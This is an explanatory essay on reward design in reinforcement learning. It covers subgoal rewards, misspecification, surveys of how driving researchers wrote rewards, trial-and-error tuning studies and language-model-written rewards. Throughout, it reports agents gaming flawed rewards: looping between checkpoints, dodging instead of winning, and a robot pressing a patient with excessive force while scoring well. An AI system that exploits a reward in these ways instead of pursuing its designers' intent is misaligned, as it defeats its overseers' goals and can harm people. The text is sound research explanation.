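Rewards for eating pellets made the agents learn much sooner, but the agents without those rewards had almost caught up by 2,500 episodes. Pellets are also unusually safe checkpoints, because the agent can eat each one only once and must eat all of them to win. Rewarding them therefore doesn't steer it away from any way of winning. The robot, by contrast, can reach G without going near A or B.

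An agent rewarded for survival collects reward on every step, as with the circling between A and B, and stops collecting it when it eats the last pellet. The reward looks just as reasonable, since a player who dies cannot win, but Zhai and colleagues report that these agents concentrated on dodging the ghost and eventually got caught.

The win rates alone don't prove that the reward was at fault. The win rate in the last row was still rising when training stopped, from 2.2% after 1,500 episodes to 7.7% after 2,000 and 12.9% after 2,500. The survival reward may have made dodging the best policy, in which case the reward would have to change, or it may only have made winning harder to learn, in which case the agents needed more training.

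### Telling a bad reward from an undertrained learner

When the MDP is small enough to solve exactly, the designer can look at the best policy to tell whether unwanted behavior comes from the reward or the learner. If the best policy does what the designer wanted and the learner doesn't, the problem is in the learner. If the best policy is unwanted, more training will not help, and the designer has to change the reward.

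Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper on a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, gives an example where behaviour alone would mislead. An agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The goal pays 10, each ordinary step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. Two pits end the episode, and the nearest is four steps from the start. Falling into a pit normally costs 10, but students can edit the rewards. Jueng tried two values:

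- With a pit reward of +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. But the exact solution still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start, while the pit is worth only about 4.0. The agent kept falling into the pit before it had found the goal, so it never learned that the goal was better.
- With a pit reward of +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs. This time the exact solution does the same, for a return of 16.86. The learner had solved the problem correctly, and the reward was wrong.

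The best policy switches from heading for the goal to heading for the pit when the pit's reward reaches about 7.77. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as a fault in the reward.

The error can also hide a flaw in the reward. On the robot's map with R = 5, a solver that stops after two sweeps produces good behaviour, and only solving the problem exactly shows that circling earns more reward.

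The check works only if the designer recognises an unwanted policy on seeing it. With R = 15, the exact solution is the designer's own plan, so a designer who doesn't know about the route through C will see nothing wrong. Solving the same map again with a goal-only reward would expose the problem, because that solution reaches G in two moves.

Most practical problems are too large to solve exactly, so bad behaviour may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a test to tell which is at fault, using only one example of better behaviour. In its example, a program learns to land a helicopter with the engine off, but lands less smoothly than a human pilot. The designer scores both landings under the written reward. If the pilot's score is higher, the reward ranks the landings correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find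 the better one. If the pilot's score is the same or lower, the reward needs to be revised. For Pacman, the designer could compare a quick win with a long game of dodging. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, put another check first. If the program flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is the problem.

The robot's map also shows a limit of Ng's test. Suppose R = 5 and a half-trained robot shuttles between S and A, for a return of about 5.26. The designer's plan scores 5.95, so the test indicates that the learner is at fault. But improving the learner would produce a robot that circles between A and B for a return of 10, so the reward is at fault too. The test misses this because it compares only the robot's current behaviour with the designer's plan, and neither has the highest return.

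## The objection that the specification contains the solution

The map with five places is small enough for the designer to compare any policy with the objective, which is for the robot to reach G soon. Someone who has only the reward function cannot do this. If the function gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 15 for G, it fixes the designer's route in some detail, but nothing in it marks A and B as mere stops on the way. The objection to such rewards consists of three claims, and each can be right where the others are wrong:

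- Lost information. The rewards alone do not show which states the designer wants for their own sake and which are only means.
- Circular evaluation. A high return shows that the solver reproduced the plan, not that the plan was any good.
- Frozen beliefs. The reward fixes the designer's picture of the environment and goes wrong when the environment changes.

### Rewarding what is wanted

The best-known version of the objection comes from Sutton and Barto, who advise designers to use rewards to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should get a reward for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. Otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even if that means losing the game.

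Knox quotes a similar rule from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which is to design a performance measure around what one wants to achieve in the environment, not around how one thinks the agent should behave. Knox's own version is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

The chess example is about bad behaviour, so it gives no reason to object to a subgoal reward under which the program plays well. With a reward of 15 at G, the robot follows its designer's plan exactly. The three claims are meant to apply to cases like this too.

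Researchers in automated planning follow a similar rule for a different reason. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) is the manual for the language in which a planning competition stated its problems. It restricts the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning what facts can hold, what actions are possible and what those actions do. It leaves out "advice", meaning hints about which actions to use for which goals. Drew McDermott, who chaired the competition committee, later condensed the rule to "physics, not advice". The committee left out advice because it wanted to compare planners on the same problems, and every planner needs different hints.

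The manual allows advice but recommends a special mark for it. The mark doesn't change what an expression means in the domain, and other planners can ignore the hint. In the manual's example, someone wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office and a pay cheque at home. One hint is to consider moving the briefcase when the planner needs to get an object to a place, but not when it only needs to get an object away from one. Deleting the hint leaves the problem unchanged, whereas deleting the rewards for A and B from the robot's reward function gives the solver a different problem with a different best policy.

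### Lost information

Suppose two designers use the robot's map. One wants the robot to reach G soon and knows only the route through A and B. The other wants it to deliver a letter at each of A, B and G. Both write the same reward function, which gives 1 for the first visit to each of the three places, so the solver returns the route S, A, B, G to both. The second designer wanted this route, but the first wanted to reach G soon, and the robot could have done so in two moves instead of three.

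Suppose someone now locks the door between B and G. The designer with the letters still wants the robot to visit A and B before going round through C, but the other designer wants it to go straight to C. The reward function cannot be right for both, and a reader cannot tell from it which of them wrote it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday version. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

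They describe the confusion as a mixture of reward and value. The reward r of a state expresses what the person wants for its own sake (terminal goals). The value V of a state also includes what the person can expect to get later, so it is high for states that are only useful (instrumental goals). A written reward conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

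(1 − β)r + βV,

where β is a number above 0 and at most 1, called the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states and measures success by the average reward per step over a very long run, without discounting. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the numbers are as follows:

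| State | Reward | Value, compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The two goals have very different rewards and almost the same value, so someone who saw only the values could not tell which goal the person wanted.

An agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 in true reward per step, the best possible. If the written reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, the instrumental goal has a written reward of about 1.94. An agent that stays there gets that on every step, while one that keeps moving on averages about 1.00, because it spends most of its time trying to leave the common state. The solver therefore keeps the agent at the instrumental goal, where the true average is −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, the solver makes this choice once value makes up just over 2% of the written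 reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they suggest that other environments are vulnerable if the agent cannot visit the highly rewarded states often and can easily return to states that are useful but unrewarding in themselves. The robot's map meets both conditions, since the episode ends at G and the robot can return to A and B any number of times.

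People can record the missing information elsewhere, such as in a program comment explaining that G is the goal and that the other rewards are there to help. This would be enough for a colleague revising the function, but not for the solver, which uses only the numbers.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that the robot should estimate what is missing. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind, and infers a probability distribution over possible objectives. This assumption can mislead the robot in the case of the two designers on the map. The written reward suits the designer with the letters perfectly and the other one only moderately, so the robot would think the letters more likely. It would be wrong whenever the reward's author had overlooked C.

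### Implementation bias

Software engineers have the same problem with specifications that describe a particular way of building a program. They call it implementation bias, which *On the nature of bias and defects in the software specification process* defines as "an arbitrary constraint in the solution space". If the designer only wants the robot at G, the requirement to pass through A and B is such a constraint.

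*Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a page of university course notes, describes how accidental features become compulsory. Some system calls in early versions of Windows had little documentation, so programmers experimented to find out what they did. They might find that a call left its result in two processor registers and write programs that read the second, when Microsoft had intended only the first. When Microsoft later rewrote the call, those programs broke, and it had to keep the accidental feature for applications it cared about.

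*On the nature of bias and defects in the software specification process* points out that some of what people call bias usefully records real constraints and decisions, and that specifiers who worry about bias may leave their specifications incomplete. For example, a designer who deletes everything except the goal might also delete the rule that the robot must keep off a wet floor.

A rule for sorting requirements from ways of meeting them would help. Pamela Zave, summarising a 1997 paper she wrote with Michael Jackson, says requirements concern only the environment. Her rule excludes statements about a program's internal workings, such as how a solver stores its values. But A, B and G are all places in the environment, so the rule does not exclude any part of the route. To separate G from the other two, one has to ask the designer.

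### Circular evaluation

The course notes also describe the clearest form of circular evaluation, in which a program is its own specification and so is correct by definition, however badly it serves its purpose. A reward of 0 for the planned action and −1 for any other has the same effect. The designer's plan gets a return of 0, the highest possible, and the shorter route through C gets −1 because its first move departs from the plan.

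A return of 0 shows that the solver works, which may be all the designer needs to know if they have already tested the plan in some other way. But it is not evidence that the robot solves the original problem well, or that the solver found the route.

The claim also applies only to decisions that the reward settles in advance. A real machine might need hundreds of motor commands to make the move from S to A. If the reward gives 1 for arriving at A and nothing for particular commands, the solver has to find the commands itself and deserves credit for them, although the designer still chose A.

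The evaluation is also not entirely circular when the reward function includes a reward for reaching the goal. If the reward at G is large enough, the solver returns a policy that goes through C instead of following the plan, so the designer can see that the plan does not have the highest return even under a reward function that favours it. With a smaller reward at G, the bonuses for A and B hide this.

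One remedy is to keep a separate measure of success. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with two functions. The agent receives the reward function, while a performance function that it can't see measures how well it did by the designers' standards. On the robot's map, the performance function could be minus the number of moves to G. A robot that circles between A and B would then fail, whatever return it had earned.

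However, a separate measure would not show the designer that a plan is mediocre. The robot that follows the plan would get −3, and the designer could tell that this is a poor score only by knowing that −2 is possible. To find that out, the designer would still have to solve the map with a goal-only reward.

### Frozen beliefs

Knox uses two reward functions for a grid to show how a reward can contain beliefs about the environment. An agent has to reach a goal cell in the shortest average time, without discounting. One function gives the familiar −1 per action until the agent arrives. The other gives 0 for an action towards the goal and −1 for any other, so its return is minus the number of suboptimal actions. Knox calls this misaligned because the designer wanted to minimise time. He then asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which actions lead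 to it.

For a small version of this grid, take a row of five cells with a charging station in cell 5 and the robot in cell 2. The robot can try to move left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits the wall at either end. Since the station is at the right-hand end, the designer can write the second function as 0 for right and −1 for left. Then someone moves the station to cell 1:

| Station | Reward | Best behaviour from cell 2 | Return |
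|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | −1 per action until the station | Right three times | −3 |
| Cell 5 | 0 for right, −1 for left | Right three times | 0 |
| Cell 1 | −1 per action until the station | Left once | −1 |
| Cell 1 | 0 for right, −1 for left | Right forever | 0 |

While the station is in cell 5, the two functions lead to the same behaviour, so testing the best policy would not distinguish them. After the station moves, the robot under the second function keeps pushing against the right-hand wall and still earns a perfect return.

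The comparison depends on how the designer writes each function. If the first function ended at cell 5 instead of at the station, it would also fail when the station moved. The second function would still work if it gave 0 for any action that reduced the distance to the station, wherever the station was. But this version still contains a belief about how to reach the station. If a wall with a gap at one end stands between the robot and the station, the robot may have to move away from the station to get around the wall, and it would be penalized by 1 for each step away.

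A reward that grades actions can be exactly right for one environment. The optimal advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected return from acting optimally from the start. If each move on the robot's map has a reward of −1, the move from S to C has an advantage of 0. The move from S to A has an advantage of −1, because it makes the journey one move longer, and the move from B back to A has −2. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others found that using these advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Knox and others also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when a learned reward only approximated the advantages.

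But the designer has to solve the map before calculating the advantages, and the numbers are correct only for that map. If someone locks the door between B and G, a robot at B will keep trying the door, just as it does under a reward for planned actions.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives a harsher example, in which a robot that maximises the written reward drives into lava and destroys itself. Its method is meant to make robots cautious in such cases by treating a reward as reliable only for the environment its designer had in mind.

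### When the route is what the designer wants

None of the three claims applies if the designer wants the route for its own sake. A choreographer who rewards a robot for performing certain steps in a certain order has not confused means with ends, because performing those steps is the goal. A high return shows that the robot performed the dance, which is what the choreographer wanted to know. The choreographer would also have no use for a shorter way across the stage.

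Safety protocols are less simple. A laboratory may require a robot to ventilate a room before it opens a gas cylinder. Ventilating is a means of avoiding accidents, but the laboratory has good reason to require it. Accidents are rare, so a robot could skip the step a hundred times without harm, and a reward based only on accidents would provide little information about the danger. The protocol still contains a belief about the environment. If the laboratory switched to a harmless gas, it would want to rewrite the protocol, whereas the choreographer would have no reason to rewrite the dance.

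Sometimes a designer can state what an order is for as well as the order itself. The PDDL manual gives the example of a plan to evacuate friendly forces from an area and then shell it. The plan lists the two actions in sequence and attaches a condition to the shelling, namely that no friendly unit is in the area. With the condition alone, a planner could skip the evacuation when the area was already empty, and could never shell an occupied one. (The manual counts the structure of such compound actions as part of the physics, so even PDDL allows a domain to prescribe how to carry something out.)

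What counts as a means also depends on whose objective one considers. The robot's designer wants it at G, but probably for some further reason, such as collecting a parcel there. For the customer waiting for the parcel, G is only a stop on the way. If the objection applied to every reward for something not wanted purely for its own sake, it would rule out almost all practical rewards, including the goal-only reward on the map. It is more reasonable to take the designer's objective as given and ask whether the reward adds anything to it.

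### Specifications that change during the work

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argue that nobody can finish a specification before starting to build. One reason is that the available technology may force a change to the specification, as when programmers store a stack (a list that grows and shrinks at one end) in a fixed-size array and so have to limit its depth. Another is that an implementation can suggest new features. For example, programmers who use an existing pattern-matching routine for a text editor's search command may notice that it handles wild cards and add them to the specification.

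Both can happen to the robot's designer. The robot's battery may run out after four moves, so the objective has to become "reach G within four moves". Or the designer may watch the robot pass through A, remember that there is post to collect there, and decide that the robot should collect it too.

This is a good argument against anyone who demands a complete statement of the objective before the first experiment, but it is weaker against the objection to plan rewards. Once the programmers decide that they want wild cards, supporting them is part of what the editor should do, and the programmers can add that to the specification. Likewise, a designer who wants the post can give a reward for collecting it. But a designer who wants A only as a way to G has not made A part of the objective, so a reward for A is still advice about how to reach G.

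### Rewards for outcomes depend on the environment too

A stronger reply is that rewards can contain beliefs about the environment even when they specify no route. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a robot has two ways to a goal. The rough way passes through a bad state, such as a collision with a table, before reaching the goal. The slippery way avoids bad states unless the robot slips, which happens with probability p and leaves it stuck in a bad state forever. The designer wants to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for the rough way and 1 − p for the slippery way, so the slippery way is better for every p below 1.

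The designer tries to express this with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of r for every step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The rough way leads to the penalty once and then the goal, so its return is

0.8 − r.

On the slippery way, a robot that slips gets the penalty forever, for a total of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The expected return is therefore

0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

The slippery way has the higher return when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. This gives the following penalties:

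| Slip probability | Penalty that makes the slippery way optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | Above 3.04 |
| 0.2 or more | None |

At a slip probability of 0.3, only a penalty below −0.48 would work, which means rewarding the robot for bumping into things. Raising the penalty does not help, because the rough way incurs one penalty for certain, while the slippery way incurs 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on average, so its expected total penalty rises faster.

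The designer named no route here but still needed to know the slip probability. So a reward can contain frozen beliefs about the environment even when it doesn't encode a plan. This is consistent with the proof by Abel and colleagues that a single task may need different rewards in different environments.

But the example also shows where this dependence came from. The designer cares whether the robot is ever in a bad state, and the reward counts how many steps it spends in one. Littman and colleagues solve the problem by adding one item of memory to the state, which records whether the robot has been in a bad state yet. The simplest reward that uses this memory gives 1 at the goal if the record is clean and nothing otherwise. The rough way then returns 0 and the slippery way 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1. (At one point the paper names the rough way as the choice under its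 corrected specification, which contradicts its own calculation.)

Littman and colleagues write such tasks as formulas in temporal logic, which can say that something must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Strict formulas can be impossible to learn. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and each of two actions keeps the robot there with a probability of either 1 or very slightly less. The right choice depends on which probability each action has, but no fixed number of trials is enough to tell. They therefore let each requirement expire with a fixed probability at every step. The designer has to choose this probability, which affects how much risk the robot will take to save time.

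In their view, rewards work best when the designer can measure everything in one unit, such as time, money or energy. A scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork is much harder to measure this way. The penalty of 1 per move on the robot's map avoids this difficulty because the designer cares only about time.

### Changing the environment and keeping the objective

Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a computer program. The environment is the input, the policy is the output, and the same program should work for every input. This suggests that a designer can test any reward by changing the environment, holding the objective fixed, and asking whether the reward would have to change.

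On the robot's map, for example, suppose that building work makes the passages from B to G and from C to G four moves longer. The designer still wants the robot to reach G soon. With 1 for each visit to A or B and 15 for G, following the plan now returns 1.9 + 0.9⁶ × 15 ≈ 9.87, and circling between A and B still returns 10. A robot that did what its designer intended before the building work now never arrives. The table applies the test to this reward and to others from this section:

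| Reward | Change in the environment | Does the reward have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per move until G | Longer passages to G | No |
| 1 for A and B, 15 for G | Longer passages to G | Yes |
| 0 for right, −1 for left | Charging station moves to the left-hand end | Yes |
| Penalty of 0.2 per step in a bad state | Slip probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 at the goal if the record is clean | Slip probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | No |
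| Reward for the steps of a dance | A shorter way across the stage | No |
| Reward for the steps of a safety protocol | A harmless gas replaces a dangerous one | Yes |

Each "yes" identifies a belief that the reward depends on, such as one about the length of a passage or the chance of slipping. A designer can then judge how likely that belief is to become false. A laboratory that doesn't plan to change its gas, for example, can keep its protocol. The test doesn't separate rewards for outcomes from rewards for routes, since the dance passes although it rewards every step, and the penalty for bad states fails although it rewards no steps.

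The designer must also be able to say what the robot should do in the changed environment. If someone closes the passage between A and B, a designer who wanted the robot to reach G will send it through C. A designer who cannot say what the robot should do has not yet decided whether visiting A and B was part of the objective.

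## How reward functions have been designed and reported

Readers of a published reward function depend on the designer's explanation to tell whether a reward expresses a goal or a plan for reaching it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how much researchers write down. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, published between 2017 and 2020. These included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They picked ten arbitrarily and worked out the whole problem specification for each, usually by writing to the paper's researchers.

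### Hints about driving

Thirteen of the 19 reward functions contained shaping, which here means any reward for a way of driving rather than for an outcome. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or overtaking, and others penalised it for changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but each can conflict with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

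A penalty for using fuel can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of danger. The difference, according to Knox and colleagues, is that someone really pays for the fuel. If the weights are right, the owner would accept the way the car trades one thing the owner wants for another. But a car that gets hit because it stayed in its lane to avoid the penalty has given up safety for something the owner never wanted.

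The count of 13 involves some judgement, and two more papers were borderline. One of them rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane was free. Only some US states require this by law, so the reward can be part of the objective in those states and a hint elsewhere.

Of the ten systems examined closely, the one by Toromanoff and colleagues came very close to using a pure plan reward. During training, software laid out an ideal path through the streets, with random turns at intersections. The reward depended on the car's distance from this path, its heading relative to the path, and how close its speed was to a target. Straying more than two metres from the path ended the episode. The car had no destination during training, so it could not earn a reward for arriving.

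Researchers used shaping in eight of the ten papers examined closely. In these eight, they never separated the rewards that defined the task from those that helped the learner, or discussed whether the added rewards changed the best policy. They acknowledged the shaping in only two. In one of these two, on a car-racing game, they also reported that the cars missed the best line round the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

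### Comparing two drives

Knox and colleagues also looked for errors in reward functions without training an agent, using a method they call comparing preference orderings. They took two courses of behaviour, one of which any reasonable person would prefer, added up the rewards for each, and checked whether the preferred one had the higher return.

Knox gives the example of a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets a return of 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0, even though anyone would rather leave the car parked.

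Knox and colleagues compared the returns that the published reward functions give for staying parked and for driving well until a crash halfway. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven the crash had the higher return. One of the seven was the racing game, where a crash injures no one. The reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA is an extreme case. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, a drive that crashes halfway therefore has a return of about 500.

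This fault is in the weights, not in any hints. A crash penalty of 1,000 would rank the two drives correctly without removing any shaping, so a reward function can pass the comparison and still contain a plan.

The two reward functions that passed the earlier test failed one about risk. If a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the outcomes are ranked correctly. But a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, even though few people would get into a car with that crash rate.

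One reward function, for a car crossing an intersection, gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waited until the 20-second limit got −1. A car that crashed on one crossing in ten would average −0.1 before the time penalty, and about −0.6 if each crossing took ten seconds, which is still better than waiting. Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds, the collision rates at which driving stops scoring better than waiting, into kilometres per collision. By their rough estimates, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

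Designers may choose such low penalties because a heavy penalty for every crash might teach the learner to avoid crashes by never moving. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start the learner with a better policy, or use the low penalty temporarily and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to decide what the true penalty is.

A reader often can't do these calculations from the published paper. The calculation for the intersection example requires the length of a time step and the time limit. Waiting returns −3 instead of −1 with the 60-second limit that the same researchers used for intersections with a blocked view. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

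This evidence covers one field over four years. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that driving researchers put too little emphasis on designing their rewards, but it cites earlier work for this. Knox and colleagues suspect, mainly from informal conversations, that other fields are similar.

### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit in a survey of 24 practitioners from companies and universities. Twenty-two of them, or 92%, had tuned their most recent reward function this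 way. (Booth and colleagues also cite the driving study as finding trial and error in every paper surveyed, but it had answers for only eight of the 19.)

The practitioners could give several answers to most questions. Ten had started by specifying a performance objective, and 13 had built in knowledge of how the agent should behave. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training, while only two scored example trajectories, a method closer to comparing preference orderings. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

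The robot's designer might go through the same process. A reward only at G leaves the learner wandering for a long time, so the designer adds 1 for A and 1 for B and sets R to 5. The robot circles between A and B, so the designer raises R to 15. Now the robot goes S, A, B, G, which looks right to the designer, who stops there. The designer never decides to make the route part of the task, but judges the robot's behaviour by whether it looks like the plan, because the plan is the only good behaviour the designer has in mind.

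This can happen even when no reward is tied to a place on the route. If a designer adjusts the weights on speed, comfort and distance until a car drives the way the designer would, the weights depend on that way of driving. The published function contains only the final weights, not the standard the designer used to judge the car's behaviour. A high return under those weights is then weak evidence that the behaviour is good, because the evaluation is circular, as explained earlier.

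Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are separate from the task's reward, or may change the task's reward after watching the agent and realising that this reward does not match the objective. Raising a bonus to get the agent past a plateau fits neither case unless the designer keeps the bonus separate from the task's reward.

### Rewards that suit one learner

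Trial and error can also fit a reward to a particular learning algorithm. On the robot's map with R = 5, a designer who tuned the reward using a solver that stops after two sweeps would be satisfied with the result. But if a colleague reused that reward with a solver that runs to completion, the robot would never arrive.

Booth and colleagues tested for this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's goal is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Eating satisfies it for one step, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for Hungry Thirsty is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The goal-only version gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

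In one study, researchers trained a standard learner with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agent went without hunger. When they changed the learner's discount factor or learning rate and ranked the functions again, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Changing the discount factor can also change the problem, so the differences may not be due entirely to the learner. Across four different algorithms, rankings of 107 reward functions had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

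One reward function gave a small bonus for being hungry but not thirsty, which in effect made drinking a checkpoint. An agent trained on it with the DDQN algorithm spent about 232,000 training steps not hungry, while one trained with A2C spent only 107. Over 30 further runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps, a smaller gap but still well beyond chance. For two of the four algorithms, including A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the one that rewarded only the goal.

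### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty. The participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. 97% of them shaped their reward function, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the goal-only reward.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted reward functions (53%) did not encode the task, because their best policies fell short in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these failed only when the food and water were far apart. Twenty-five worked when the two were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

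One participant's function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two problems, and 1 for having neither. An agent can stay at the water, hungry but not thirsty, for a little under 0.5 per step, or it can walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back. Ignoring discounting, going back and forth averages roughly 0.67 per step if the food is three steps away, but only 0.41 if it is nine steps away, because the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives. The reward therefore depends on a belief about the map, as in the earlier examples of frozen beliefs. The participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

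Booth and colleagues attribute many of these errors to how participants chose the rewards. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which can make a mediocre condition worth more than a good one if the agent can stay in it longer.

They also report, less convincingly, that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if one of the participant's earlier reward functions did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This doesn't show that the submitted reward did better with the participant's own settings, so some participants may simply have chosen a worse reward. Participants could also win a bonus if their agent, trained with their own algorithm, was among the ten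 best, which gave them a good reason to tune for that algorithm.

The study covers a single small task with a known objective, and an hour is little time to work on it. Engineers with weeks might catch more of their errors, but they would also be working on tasks with no known right answer to check against.

### Grading a reward function

Comparing preference orderings gives a yes or no for each pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a grade, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several courses of behaviour, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in the opposite order and there are no ties, the coefficient is

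(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Earlier measures of this kind compared a reward function with a known correct one, which designers seldom have. This one needs only the person's ranking, and reward shaping that preserves the goal does not change its value.

On the robot's map, a person who knew all the routes would rank S, C, G first, the plan second and circling last. The table gives the coefficient for rewards of 1 at A and B and R at G, first with all three behaviours and then without the route through C:

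| R | Order of returns, highest first | Coefficient | Without the route through C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Circling, plan, shorter route | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | Plan, shorter route, circling | 0.33 | 1 |
| 30 | Shorter route, plan, circling | 1 | 1 |

With R = 15, the reward scores perfectly against the ranking of a designer who doesn't know about C, but poorly against the ranking of someone who does. How informative the coefficient is therefore depends on which behaviours the person ranks.

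Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to select good reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Their success rate was 41% higher with the coefficient than with the reward functions alone, and 82% preferred having it. The results are encouraging, but the group was small and the task was again Hungry Thirsty. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them.

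### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also begun to automate the trial and error. In a system called Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as short programs. A learner trains with each one, and the model uses the results to revise the most successful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots.

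The programs are mostly weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A sum for picking up a cube, for example, might have separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding it. These terms resemble checkpoints, except that the plan now comes from the language model.

Most of these systems keep the reward separate from the measure of success. They select rewards by a benchmark score and never give the model the reward function that came with the environment. This is close to Booth and colleagues' recommendation to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. But the selected reward is the one that worked best with a particular learner, so it may not suit another.

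The separation helps only if the benchmark score measures what people want. Two of the researchers who made the comparison watched recordings and rated how fully the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for a set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). In one task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the environment's own reward function even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

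The researchers also rated naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task as they expected. Nine of 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers scripted two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned about as much.

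There were only two raters, and both helped write the study, so the exact figures matter less than these examples. The meaning of a low naturalness rating also depends on the task. In walking, the manner of moving is part of the task. In other tasks, a low rating may only mean that the robot found a method the rater had not thought of. For example, a designer who expected to see the robot at A might well give a low rating to the route through C.

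## Rewarded steps, reward misspecification and specification gaming

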